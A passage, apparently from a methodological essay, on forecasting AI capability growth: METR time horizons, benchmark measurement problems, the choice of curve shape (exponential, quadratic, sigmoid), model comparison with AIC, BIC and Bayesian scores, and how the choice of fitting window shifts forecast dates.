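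They attributed the gap to SWE-bench's task times, which people had estimated rather than measured, and thought the estimates were too low for the easier tasks. Underestimating the times for easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak models, which makes the trend look steeper. For this to explain the whole gap, a tenfold difference in length on METR's scale would have to correspond to about a hundredfold difference on SWE-bench's. That is a large distortion, and part of the gap may be real, since developers work hard on this benchmark and models may have improved faster on it.

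METR has also compared time horizons across other kinds of work. It found that they grow exponentially at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. The similar rates are weaker support for a forecast if the measures share errors, because the measures could then agree and all be wrong. A critic writing at Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed task times, use similarly unrealistic tasks and are targets for the same companies' training. The method also works poorly for tasks that involve understanding videos, where METR found only a weak relation between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it.

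*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a labour-market study, is the largest test outside software. The team had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of the job then gave over 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning that a manager would accept it without edits.

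Success depended only slightly on task length. At the average success rate of 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered success by about 6.6 percentage points. In half of the 22 job families, including law and healthcare, the data showed no clear relation. A time horizon means little for those jobs, because no particular length separates the tasks a model can do from those it cannot.

Mertens and colleagues nevertheless calculated a doubling time, and at 2.7 months it is far shorter than METR's seven. They do not recommend it as a measure of speed. The doubling time depends on two quantities, the rate at which success improves at a fixed length and the slope of success against length:

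doubling time = slope × log₁₀ 2 ÷ yearly gain in log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. When the slope is close to zero, a tiny improvement moves the point where the curve crosses 50% far to the right. Mertens and colleagues give the extreme case of an almost flat curve that shifts up very slightly, which adds virtually no automation but produces an extremely short doubling time.

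Their figures show how misleading this can be. Their slope is 0.27 log-odds per tenfold increase in length, so a doubling time of 2.7 months implies a gain of about 0.36 log-odds a year. When they refitted the data of Kwa and colleagues in the same form, the slope was 1.08, so a doubling time of 207 days implies a gain of about 0.57 log-odds a year. By this rough calculation, which ignores the different periods and models, success rose faster on METR's tasks even though the doubling time there is two and a half times as long.

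Even within the labour-market study, the two ways of stating speed can give opposite results. When Mertens and colleagues raised the required quality from minimally sufficient to superior, the doubling time fell from 2.7 to 1.6 months, which implies faster progress, but the time for the failure rate to halve rose from 2.2–2.8 years to 3.2–4.5 years, which implies slower progress. They prefer to report the change in the success rate, which rose from 60% to 70% for 90-minute tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

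They also looked for reasons why their slope might be wrong. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data barely changes METR's slope, and the workers' time estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5, which is implausibly large, to explain the difference between the two slopes. They think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks mostly have one correct outcome, whereas theirs are open-ended. Their study also left out work that requires files, software or repeated contact with other people, and it limited answers to 700 words, which might have hurt performance on some longer tasks.

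The same arithmetic explains an even more extreme result from METR's own data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the horizon is where two falling success curves cross, and how fast it grows depends on the difference between their slopes. If both slopes stay constant, the two doubling times imply that the human curve is about 72% as steep as the models'. As that figure approaches 100%, the crossing point moves towards infinity. The definition is easy to defend because many forecasts compare models with people, but it makes the forecast extremely sensitive to how often METR's contractors gave up.

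### Capability has no natural unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nothing could settle which of these measures shows the true pace of progress, because capability has no natural unit. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better. A test can rank people without measuring how far apart they are. To say that progress is exponential, or that it has sped up, we need a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature.

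Lewis reviews the usual capability measures. Benchmark scores have floors and ceilings, and the last ten points can be much harder or much easier to gain than the first ten. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that every benchmark's score follows the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, and the spacing between models depends on that assumption. A different curve could fit about as well and would space the models differently.

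Time horizons look more promising because time has a true zero and real multiples. But Lewis shows that METR's log horizon is close to a linear function of the raw share of tasks solved, with the horizon doubling for about every six additional percentage points. The exponential growth in horizons then comes from how task lengths are distributed, which Lewis thinks has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. A mathematics student may finish in an hour what would take a schoolchild months, but we would hesitate to call the student a thousand times more capable.

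Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If the horizon were literally an amount of capability, this gain of 426 minutes would exceed all previous progress in AI, which is implausible. On the logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, or roughly eight points of raw score.

Lewis applies this to the acceleration that both the time horizon and Epoch AI's index show around 2024. METR's shortest tasks come from a different source than its longer ones, and the trend bends at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would produce a bend there. Epoch AI's index added many new benchmarks at about the same time, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. These separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is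 a single benchmark that did not change in this way.

If so, the two measures share an artefact and do not confirm each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Reasoning models arrived in the same period, and a real acceleration would look much the same as an artefact in these data.

The argument weakens some forecasts more than others. A forecast that models will pass half of a given set of month-long tasks by 2029 needs no unit of capability, because anyone can check it by running the tasks. The forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to fit a straight line, because a line that is straight in log horizon is curved in hours. Claims about the size of a jump or a change of pace depend entirely on the unit. Lewis concedes that the good fit between log time and success is an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise, and that fit gives the logarithmic scale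 some practical support.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

If a forecast is about real work, forecasters can also check benchmark time horizons against workplace data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) does this with data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about agents in their own research. METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models, so Naam converted those models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

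The twelve-minute figure can be reconciled with OpenAI's earlier claims, because a system that can do some long tasks may still fail at many shorter ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), from September, announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's source is a later OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), from 18 November. Udinmwen's TechRadar article on OpenAI's data, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reported that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

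The time-horizon formula can be used to check whether the reported 46% success rate is consistent with Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If a two-to-four-hour task typically takes 170 minutes and the slope is 0.6, as for Opus 4.6, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 130 minutes. Multiplying by 0.099, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at that slope, gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The two figures are therefore consistent, and the curve inside OpenAI may be no flatter than METR's.

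The gap of 33 times is harder to interpret. One figure was converted from another index into a range that METR's suite can no longer measure. The other comes from real projects with unclear goals and missing context, where METR has long said that agents do worse. The type of work also matters a great deal. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed in 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 80% horizon is also the figure most sensitive to small changes. If a tenth of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would make the 80% horizon about a third as long.

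Even a constant gap would shift forecast dates by nearly three years, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 207 days each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. But four months is a short period, and researchers hand over different work as agents improve. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. If two-hour jobs in October were messier than two-hour jobs in June, the measured growth would understate the agents' improvement. Without a fixed set of internal tasks, it is hard to know how much of the difference this explains. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons do not transfer directly to research work, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving at that work.

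### Matching the measure to a predictor

Once they have a measure, forecasters need a predictor recorded for the same models. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an obvious candidate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast using training compute but became an audit of the public record. Of the 62 AI systems selected, 43 had a training compute estimate and 26 had a METR time horizon as of 12 August 2026, but only seven had both.

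The two records cover different kinds of model. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute estimate and none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. Costa's record uses only horizons from METR's current suite. According to its update log, METR also measured several open models in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so an analyst who combined results from the two versions of the suite would have a few more than seven systems with both measures.

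Seven data points are too few for much of a search over predictors. They also come from closed systems that are close together in time. Compute figures are not missing at random, because disclosure varies with the developer, the date and whether the weights are open. An analyst who uses only the complete cases is mostly studying older models. Release date is the usual predictor partly because it is the only one available for every model, which is little evidence that it predicts better than compute. Backtests on other benchmarks can compare the two.

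The record also depends heavily on one organisation. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit, 52 come from METR's current suite. By a standard concentration index, this is equivalent to having fewer than two sources of equal size. An error in METR's method would therefore affect most of the evidence.

Combining versions of a benchmark can distort a trend because the scale may have changed. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. Plotting the new log horizons against the old gave a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the versions differed only by a constant factor. At 1.21, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite had about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Applied to the whole trend, this stretching would shorten the doubling time from 207 days to 172 with no change in the models,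 and the slope's interval gives a range of 149 to 203 days.

Seven systems are too few to rely on that figure, and Costa's method ignores the errors in the old horizons. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 shared systems. He also compared the multiple-choice test MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, and found a slope of 0.98 with scores in log-odds, 1.31 in percentages and 1.98 in logarithms. An analyst who joins the two tests into one series could find that the new test preserves the old spacing between models or nearly doubles it, depending on the scale.

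## Choosing the shape of the curve

After choosing a measure and a predictor, a forecaster has to decide what kind of curve to fit to the data. The choice often makes little difference within the years the data cover, but it can change the forecast a great deal.

### The usual candidates

Write h for the time horizon and t for time in years. These are the shapes that appear most often in forecasts:

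| Shape | Formula | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | h = h₀ × 2^(t/d) | Every doubling takes the same time, d |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | log h = a + bt + ct² | With c above zero, each doubling is quicker than the last |
| Power law in the logarithm | log h = a + b × t^p | Faster than exponential if p is above 1, slower if below |
| Double exponential | log h = a + b × e^(ct) | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
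| Hyperbolic | h = A ÷ (T − t)^q | Reaches infinity at date T |
| Logistic | h = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Nearly exponential at first, slows after date m, levels off at L |

Growth is superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the forecast *AI 2027* assumes growth of this kind. Analysts who work with log h often call exponential growth "linear".

Economic theory might seem to rule the exponential out. Suppose that capability A speeds up its own growth, so that

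dA/dt = k × A^r

Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. If r is even slightly higher, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists therefore call exponential growth a knife-edge case. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) replies that this argument depends mostly on the assumed formula. If growth follows A × log A instead, the result is a double exponential, which never reaches infinity. Even under the original formula, A may take decades to reach infinity. If A is measured in multiples of today's level and its current doubling time is 207 days, it reaches infinity in about 8 years when r = 1.1 and about 82 years when r = 1.01.

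### Two curves that agree on the past

Take an exponential that doubles every six months and a quadratic with a slight upward bend:

log₂ h = 2t

log₂ h = 0.2 + 1.6t + 0.1t²

| Year | Exponential | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 1.1 minutes |
| 1 | 4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 | 256 minutes | 294 minutes |
| 6 | 68 hours | 180 hours |
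| 8 | 1,092 hours | 11,530 hours |

In years 0 to 4 the curves never differ by more than 15%. That is far less than the uncertainty in a single measured horizon, since changing the fitting method alone changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5. By year 8 the curves differ tenfold. The gap between the dates at which they reach a threshold depends on how far away the threshold is. The quadratic reaches one month of work about eight months before the exponential, and 125 years of work about two and a half years before it.

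If the quadratic were the true curve, an analyst who fitted an exponential to years 0 to 4 would get an R² of 0.997 and have no reason to suspect that the exponential was wrong.

### METR's case for the exponential

Kwa and colleagues compared their exponential with a straight line in hours and with a hyperbola, and found that both fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 poorly. They ruled out more flexible curves because, with only twelve models and an R² already at 0.96 or more, such curves would probably fit noise. A double exponential closely approximates an exponential when c is small, so it can always fit at least as well, and a slightly better fit would be only weak evidence for it.

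They set the logistic curve aside because its early part looks exponential and their data showed no sign of levelling off. METR adds that when analysts have data for only the early part of such a curve, small differences in those data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (final levels).

This is a good argument for using the exponential as a default, because a simple curve that is slightly wrong often predicts better than a complicated one with badly estimated parameters. It also rules out linear growth. It does not establish that growth is exactly exponential, since an R² of 0.96 is compatible with a gentle bend. The paper contains a hint of such a bend, as o3 lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

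### What a penalty for complexity can detect

Statisticians have formal versions of METR's argument, which charge a curve for each parameter. For a least-squares fit to n points with k estimated quantities, the two best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and a lower score is better. With twelve AI models, adding a bend to a straight line has to cut RSS by 15% to improve the score under AIC, by 19% under BIC, and by 32% under the version of AIC that corrects for small samples.

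AIC estimates how well a curve would predict new data from the same range of dates. BIC estimates which candidate curve is most probable given the existing data. Neither accounts for how far the forecast date is from the data.

A rough calculation for METR's trend shows how much that matters. Suppose the twelve models came out at equal intervals from February 2019 to April 2025, with a doubling time of 207 days and an R² of 0.96. An analyst using the corrected AIC would choose a straight line over any curve with a bend smaller than about 0.12 doublings per year squared. An upward bend just under that limit would bring the date for a one-month horizon forward from mid-2029 to autumn 2027. A downward bend of the same size would end growth in 2029, with the horizon still well short of a month.

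*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the corrected AIC to real horizons and converts the scores into Akaike weights, which add up to 1 and express the relative support for each curve. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential and the hyperbola were practically tied, at 0.55 and 0.45, although Kwa and colleagues had found the hyperbola a poor fit. The analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because its author considered their measurements unreliable. The author also warns that the weights are sensitive to which models are included.

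For the human-relative horizon, which is defined by comparison with METR's human testers and can become infinite, the hyperbola got 0.99. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, seemed to confirm the hyperbola, with a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes against 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But if better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's curve implies, the figure for Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes.

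Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a test on data left out of the fit. Epoch AI fitted each of its eight curves to the early data, scored the curve's predictions of later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. It decided beforehand that the main test would be the error on predictions up to six months ahead. Across the three measures that showed a speed-up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. On any single measure, though, several superexponential curves did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

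This comes closer to real forecasting than AIC does, but six months is short. In the example above, the two curves differ by a factor of only 1.3 six months after the last data point, a difference that noise can easily hide.

### Four shapes fitted to the same results

The most thorough comparison of shapes is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, early 2026). Moss used one Bayesian model to estimate task difficulties, the abilities of AI models and the trend. Such a model combines prior assumptions with data to give a probability distribution for every unknown. Moss compared four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

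To compare them, Moss used a score that adds up the log probability each version gives to every result when that result is left out of the fit. The four scores differed by at most about six points, and the predicted success rates were nearly equally accurate. The forecasts were not close at all. These are the mean dates for 50% success, with 95% intervals:

| Shape | One month of work | 125 years of work |
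|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which uses it for an AI able to take over coding. The linear and quadratic curves give mean dates that differ by 10 months for the one-month threshold and by 31 months for the 125-year threshold. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity, but the data did not change its estimated date from the one implied by the prior assumptions.

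The choice between a linear and a quadratic curve moves the forecast date for reaching 125 years more than the definition of 80% success does, though that definition is one of the most contentious choices in the same analysis. Moss distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from average success across all tasks of that length. Switching from the first definition to the second delays the date by 20 months with the linear curve and by 10 months with the quadratic.

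Taken at face value, a gap of six points in log probability would mean odds of about 400 to 1, so Moss is treating most of the gap as noise by considering the shapes nearly tied. This is reasonable, because the score sums over many task results, while only a limited number of AI models provide information about the path over time. Leaving out one result at a time is also an easy test for a growth curve, since the fit still includes results from before and after the omitted one. The score could therefore hardly have shown which shape extrapolates better.

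A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Moss had used only the current task suite and its more recent models. He guessed that a straight line and a power law with an exponent slightly above one would fit the whole period best. Moss then merged the old and new data and refitted all four shapes. The scores came even closer together, within about three points. But the older models add a visible kink that no single smooth curve fits well, so the scores may be close partly because all four shapes fit equally badly. Moss prefers to leave the early models out, and the two did not reach agreement on how far back the data should go.

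Moss's intervals are also too narrow, as the post acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. It also assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to log time. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the exponential growth, found almost no rise in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If they are right, steadily improving models would pass through that range unusually fast. The horizon's growth would appear to speed up and then slow down even though the underlying pace stayed the same, and a flexible curve would fit both changes as if they were real.

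### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Of the four shapes, the S-curve has the most drastic implications, and data from a period of growth say the least about it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why. ("Sigmoid" is the general term for an S-curve.) The logistic curve solves the equation

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

The last bracket slows growth by 5% when y is 5% of the ceiling L, and would slow it by 2.5% if the ceiling were twice as high. To tell the two ceilings apart at that point, an analyst would have to detect a difference of about 2.5% in the growth rate, but METR's 95% interval for its doubling time extends almost 20% on either side of the estimate.

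Other S-curves make the ceiling even harder to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues describe a brake that has no effect until y reaches half the ceiling, L. Growth is exactly exponential until that point, so even infinitely many noiseless measurements taken before then could not be used to estimate L. The logistic formula makes the ceiling estimable in principle only because it ties late behaviour to early behaviour, and the estimate is spurious if the real process has no such tie.

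In one of their simulations, they drew five noisy points from the rising part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88. They had started from the assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, which averages 1, so on average the data moved the estimate away from the truth. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average estimate was 1.04.

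Fits to early data also tend to place the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, too close to the present, and the ceiling too low, at around twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues cite decades of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak, and a July 2020 paper predicting that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that whatever limits growth takes effect early.

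A logistic curve is a sensible choice for benchmark scores because they cannot exceed 100%. Time horizons have no such limit, so this reason for choosing a logistic curve does not apply to them.

### A plateau fitted to METR's data

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's time horizons and finds that the inflection point has already passed. The first version, from February, reports a mean squared error of 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential.

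The comparison is in-sample, but the scale is a bigger problem. The errors are measured in the horizon itself, not its logarithm, and if the unit is minutes, they correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. On that scale, only the latest models have much effect. An estimate for GPT-5 that is 20% off adds about 750 to the sum of squares, while an estimate for GPT-2 that is ten times too high adds less than 0.1. The analysts chose their sigmoid to make this error small. METR chose its exponential to make the error in logarithms small, so it was bound to do worse here. The February version concedes that the comparison is unfair for this reason.

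An earlier analysis made the same mistake in favour of explosive growth. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post from 2025, reported that a hyperbola fitted much better than an exponential. Its author had fitted the hyperbola to raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When a reader refitted the exponential to raw horizons, its squared error fell to about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The author promptly acknowledged the error.

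A logistic curve's growth starts to slow at exactly half its final height, so the sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The fit puts that point around the middle of 2025. The forum user tdko listed METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which Cotra puts at about five hours, was already above that ceiling, and Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with twelve hours, so the simple sigmoid failed within weeks. Even the lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, exceeds the implied ceiling.

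*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026, ranks this forecast first in a list of cases where people saw a sigmoid too early. Next are official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that installations would level off, and United Nations projections of falling birth rates. The list includes only failures, so it cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two components, the base model and reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the base component and June 2026 for reasoning. Until about July 2026, this model and METR's exponential predict much the same horizons, so the strong AI models of early 2026 are consistent with both. After that, the two-component forecast flattens, partly because the model assumes that both components level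 off. The paper says that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would change the forecast.

Time horizons are now a poor way to test this forecast, because METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded task suite as nearly saturated. Other evidence counts against the plateau, including METR's November finding that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. The paper presents its models as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. Moss's results support the claim that exponential forecasts are fragile.

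### Averaging over shapes

If the data cannot choose a shape, a forecaster can keep several and give each a weight. The variance of the combined forecast then has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the shapes + variance between their mean dates

If the three shapes in Moss's table that reach 125 years are weighted equally, and each distribution is roughly normal, the combined mean falls around the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years, compared with 0.6 for the linear shape alone. The 95% range runs from roughly the second half of 2028 to the middle of 2033, about twice as wide as the linear one. The variance within shapes averages about 0.8 years squared and the variance between their means is about 1.2, so most of the variance comes from not knowing the shape. A forecaster who reports only the linear interval leaves out that uncertainty about the shape.

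The forecaster also has to choose how to weight the curves. Equal weights for the three curves give superexponential growth two thirds of the total, because two of the three are superexponential. Splitting the weight equally between exponential and superexponential growth, and then equally between the two superexponential curves, moves the mean to spring 2031. Moss considers a forecaster who is convinced of superexponential growth and divides the weight between the quadratic and the power law. The two means in the table then average to March 2030. Adding another superexponential curve to an equally weighted list would make the forecast date earlier without any new data.

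Including the S-curve makes a larger difference. Giving it a quarter of the weight puts about a quarter of the probability on "never", so the forecast has no mean date and its 95% range has no upper end. The median moves from late 2030 to late 2031.

For a forecaster with no theory of when growth will stop, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will on average last as long again as it has lasted so far. If the present trend began in 2019, it has run for seven years, and under the essay's assumptions the chance that it ends within two more is

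1 − 7 ÷ (7 + 2) ≈ 22%

Counting from 2017, the year the essay gives for the first GPT model, lowers that figure to 18%. The rule uses no information about chips, data or research, but it gives the plateau a weight without estimating a ceiling from the rising part of the curve.

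## Choosing which years to fit

The fitting window determines the growth rate that a forecast extrapolates. A long window includes years when developers built AI models quite differently from how they do today, but shortening it may leave only a few models to fit. For time horizons, analysts using different windows have found doubling times ranging from about three to seven months.

### Doubling times by period

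Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. When they used only models from 2023 onwards and left out the very short tasks, they got 172 days. As of August 2025, the doubling time was about 135 days for models released that year and 185 days for models released in 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later put the 2025 figure at roughly three and a half months, or 107 days. Claude Opus 4.5, which had a far longer horizon than any earlier model, came out in November.

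METR revised its task suite in January 2026. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that, on the new suite, horizons doubled every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for models from 2025 alone. Part of the change may come from the new suite, since Costa found that it widens the differences between models.

To see what these rates imply, take the one-month threshold of 167 hours and start from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025:

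167 hours ÷ 110 minutes ≈ 91 ≈ 2^6.5, which is six and a half doublings

6.5 × 207 days ≈ 3.7 years, or December 2028

This is earlier than METR's central estimate of mid-2029 because o3 was above the trend line. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and with Claude Opus 4.6 as the starting point. That model had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so it needed only 3.8 more doublings.

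| Models used | Doubling time | One month, starting from o3 | One month, starting from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | December 2028 | April 2028 |
| 2023 to 2025, longer tasks only | 172 days | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 2024 | 143 days | November 2027 | August 2027 |
| 2025, as of August | 135 days | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| 2024 and 2025, revised suite | about 4 months | June 2027 | May 2027 |
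| 2025, revised suite | about 3 months | November 2026 | January 2027 |

The choice of window moves the forecast date by 25 months when the extrapolation starts from o3 and by 15 months when it starts from Opus 4.6. The shift is smaller from Opus 4.6 because fewer doublings remain.

Opus 4.6 can also be used to check the rates. At 207 days per doubling, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes would have grown to 4.9 hours by February 2026, and at 143 days to 7.7 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so forecasts for early 2026 based on the long trend were too low, at least on METR's standard measure. Barry's lowest alternative estimate for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, is close to the long trend, but the same corrections would probably lower the figure for o3 too.

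A year of fast growth can also reflect a one-time jump. A reader commented on *METR Time Horizons* that the 80% horizons seem to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and return to the earlier slope after o3. The post's author also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer expand as fast.

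### METR's sensitivity figure

Kwa and colleagues tested how much the one-month date depends on different sources of error. For each source, they altered the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, runs and models, tried ten combinations of task weighting and curve-fitting settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the spread of human times. The resulting 80% range for the date is about two years wide and centres on mid-2029.

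Fitting only the seven models from 2024 and 2025 moved the centre of the forecast roughly two years earlier. That shift is about as large as the full width of the 80% range, which does not account for the choice of years.

Kwa and colleagues had reasonable grounds at the time for keeping the long window. There were few recent models, and when they extended the 172-day line backwards, it agreed with the older models within the margin of error. They recommended that later researchers test formally for a change in slope if the fast growth continued.

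### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI ran such an analysis on its own index in late 2025. It took the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and November 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the data, and kept the date with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

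The broken line scored better than a single straight line on both AIC and BIC, which penalize complexity. Its AIC was 43.6 against 48.8, and its BIC was 47.0 against 50.4. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line had the lower AIC in about 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The date and size of the break are much less certain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The same method applied to METR's time horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of only 1.4-fold.

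Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with smooth acceleration until its report of April 2026. In that report, it preferred separate lines for reasoning models and other models. These lines differ in height as well as slope, so the arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then growth two to three times as fast. Splitting the data by type of model is better than searching for a break date because the split is based on a possible cause, but Epoch AI chose it after the speed-up was visible. Within the same few months, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and to run models with more computing power, so the data can't show which change caused the speed-up. WeirdML, the measure with no speed-up, had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, and a test on so little data could easily miss a break.

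The 2026 models are better evidence because they did not exist when Epoch AI chose the break. The table shows what an analyst would have forecast at the end of 2025 by fitting straight lines to Epoch AI's published scores from different starting dates. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November.

| First model in the window | Models | Points per year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 (actual 162.5) | Forecast for 9 November 2026 (actual 174) |
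|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 10.9 | 156.9 | 161.5 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 12.7 | 159.4 | 164.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 12 | 16.0 | 163.4 | 170.1 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 | 13.5 | 161.1 | 166.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, April 2025 | 6 | 12.6 | 160.3 | 165.6 |
| Gopher, with Epoch AI's break | 17 | 15.5 after the break | 162.9 | 169.4 |

Epoch AI's broken line predicted the June record to within half a point, while the single line through all 17 models was 5.6 points too low. Relative to the single line, the broken line has a skill of 0.92 in June and 0.63 in November. These are only two dates, and Epoch AI has re-estimated the index since 2025, which moved some scores by about a point. Still, the broken line was more accurate than the single line on both dates, even though its break date was chosen after the fact by searching 5,000 candidates.

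The table also shows that results from short windows depend heavily on the starting model. Moving the start from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus removes only one of 13 models, but raises the slope from 12.7 to 16.0 points a year and the November forecast by more than five points. GPT-4's score was unusually high for its date, so including it flattens the line. An analyst could defend either start, since GPT-4 began a generation of models and Claude 3 Opus was the first to beat it on this index. Starting later still does not keep raising the slope, because scores rose more slowly during 2025 than during the jump to reasoning models in late 2024.

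All six forecasts for November were too low. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a new line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June. The line rose 14 points a year and projected a score of about 168 for 9 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Claude Fable 5.2 reached the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the line. Adding this one model raises the slope to about 15.6 points a year.

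### Testing for a break after searching for its date

The usual test for a break compares the squared errors of the two fits. For two lines that must meet, the statistic is

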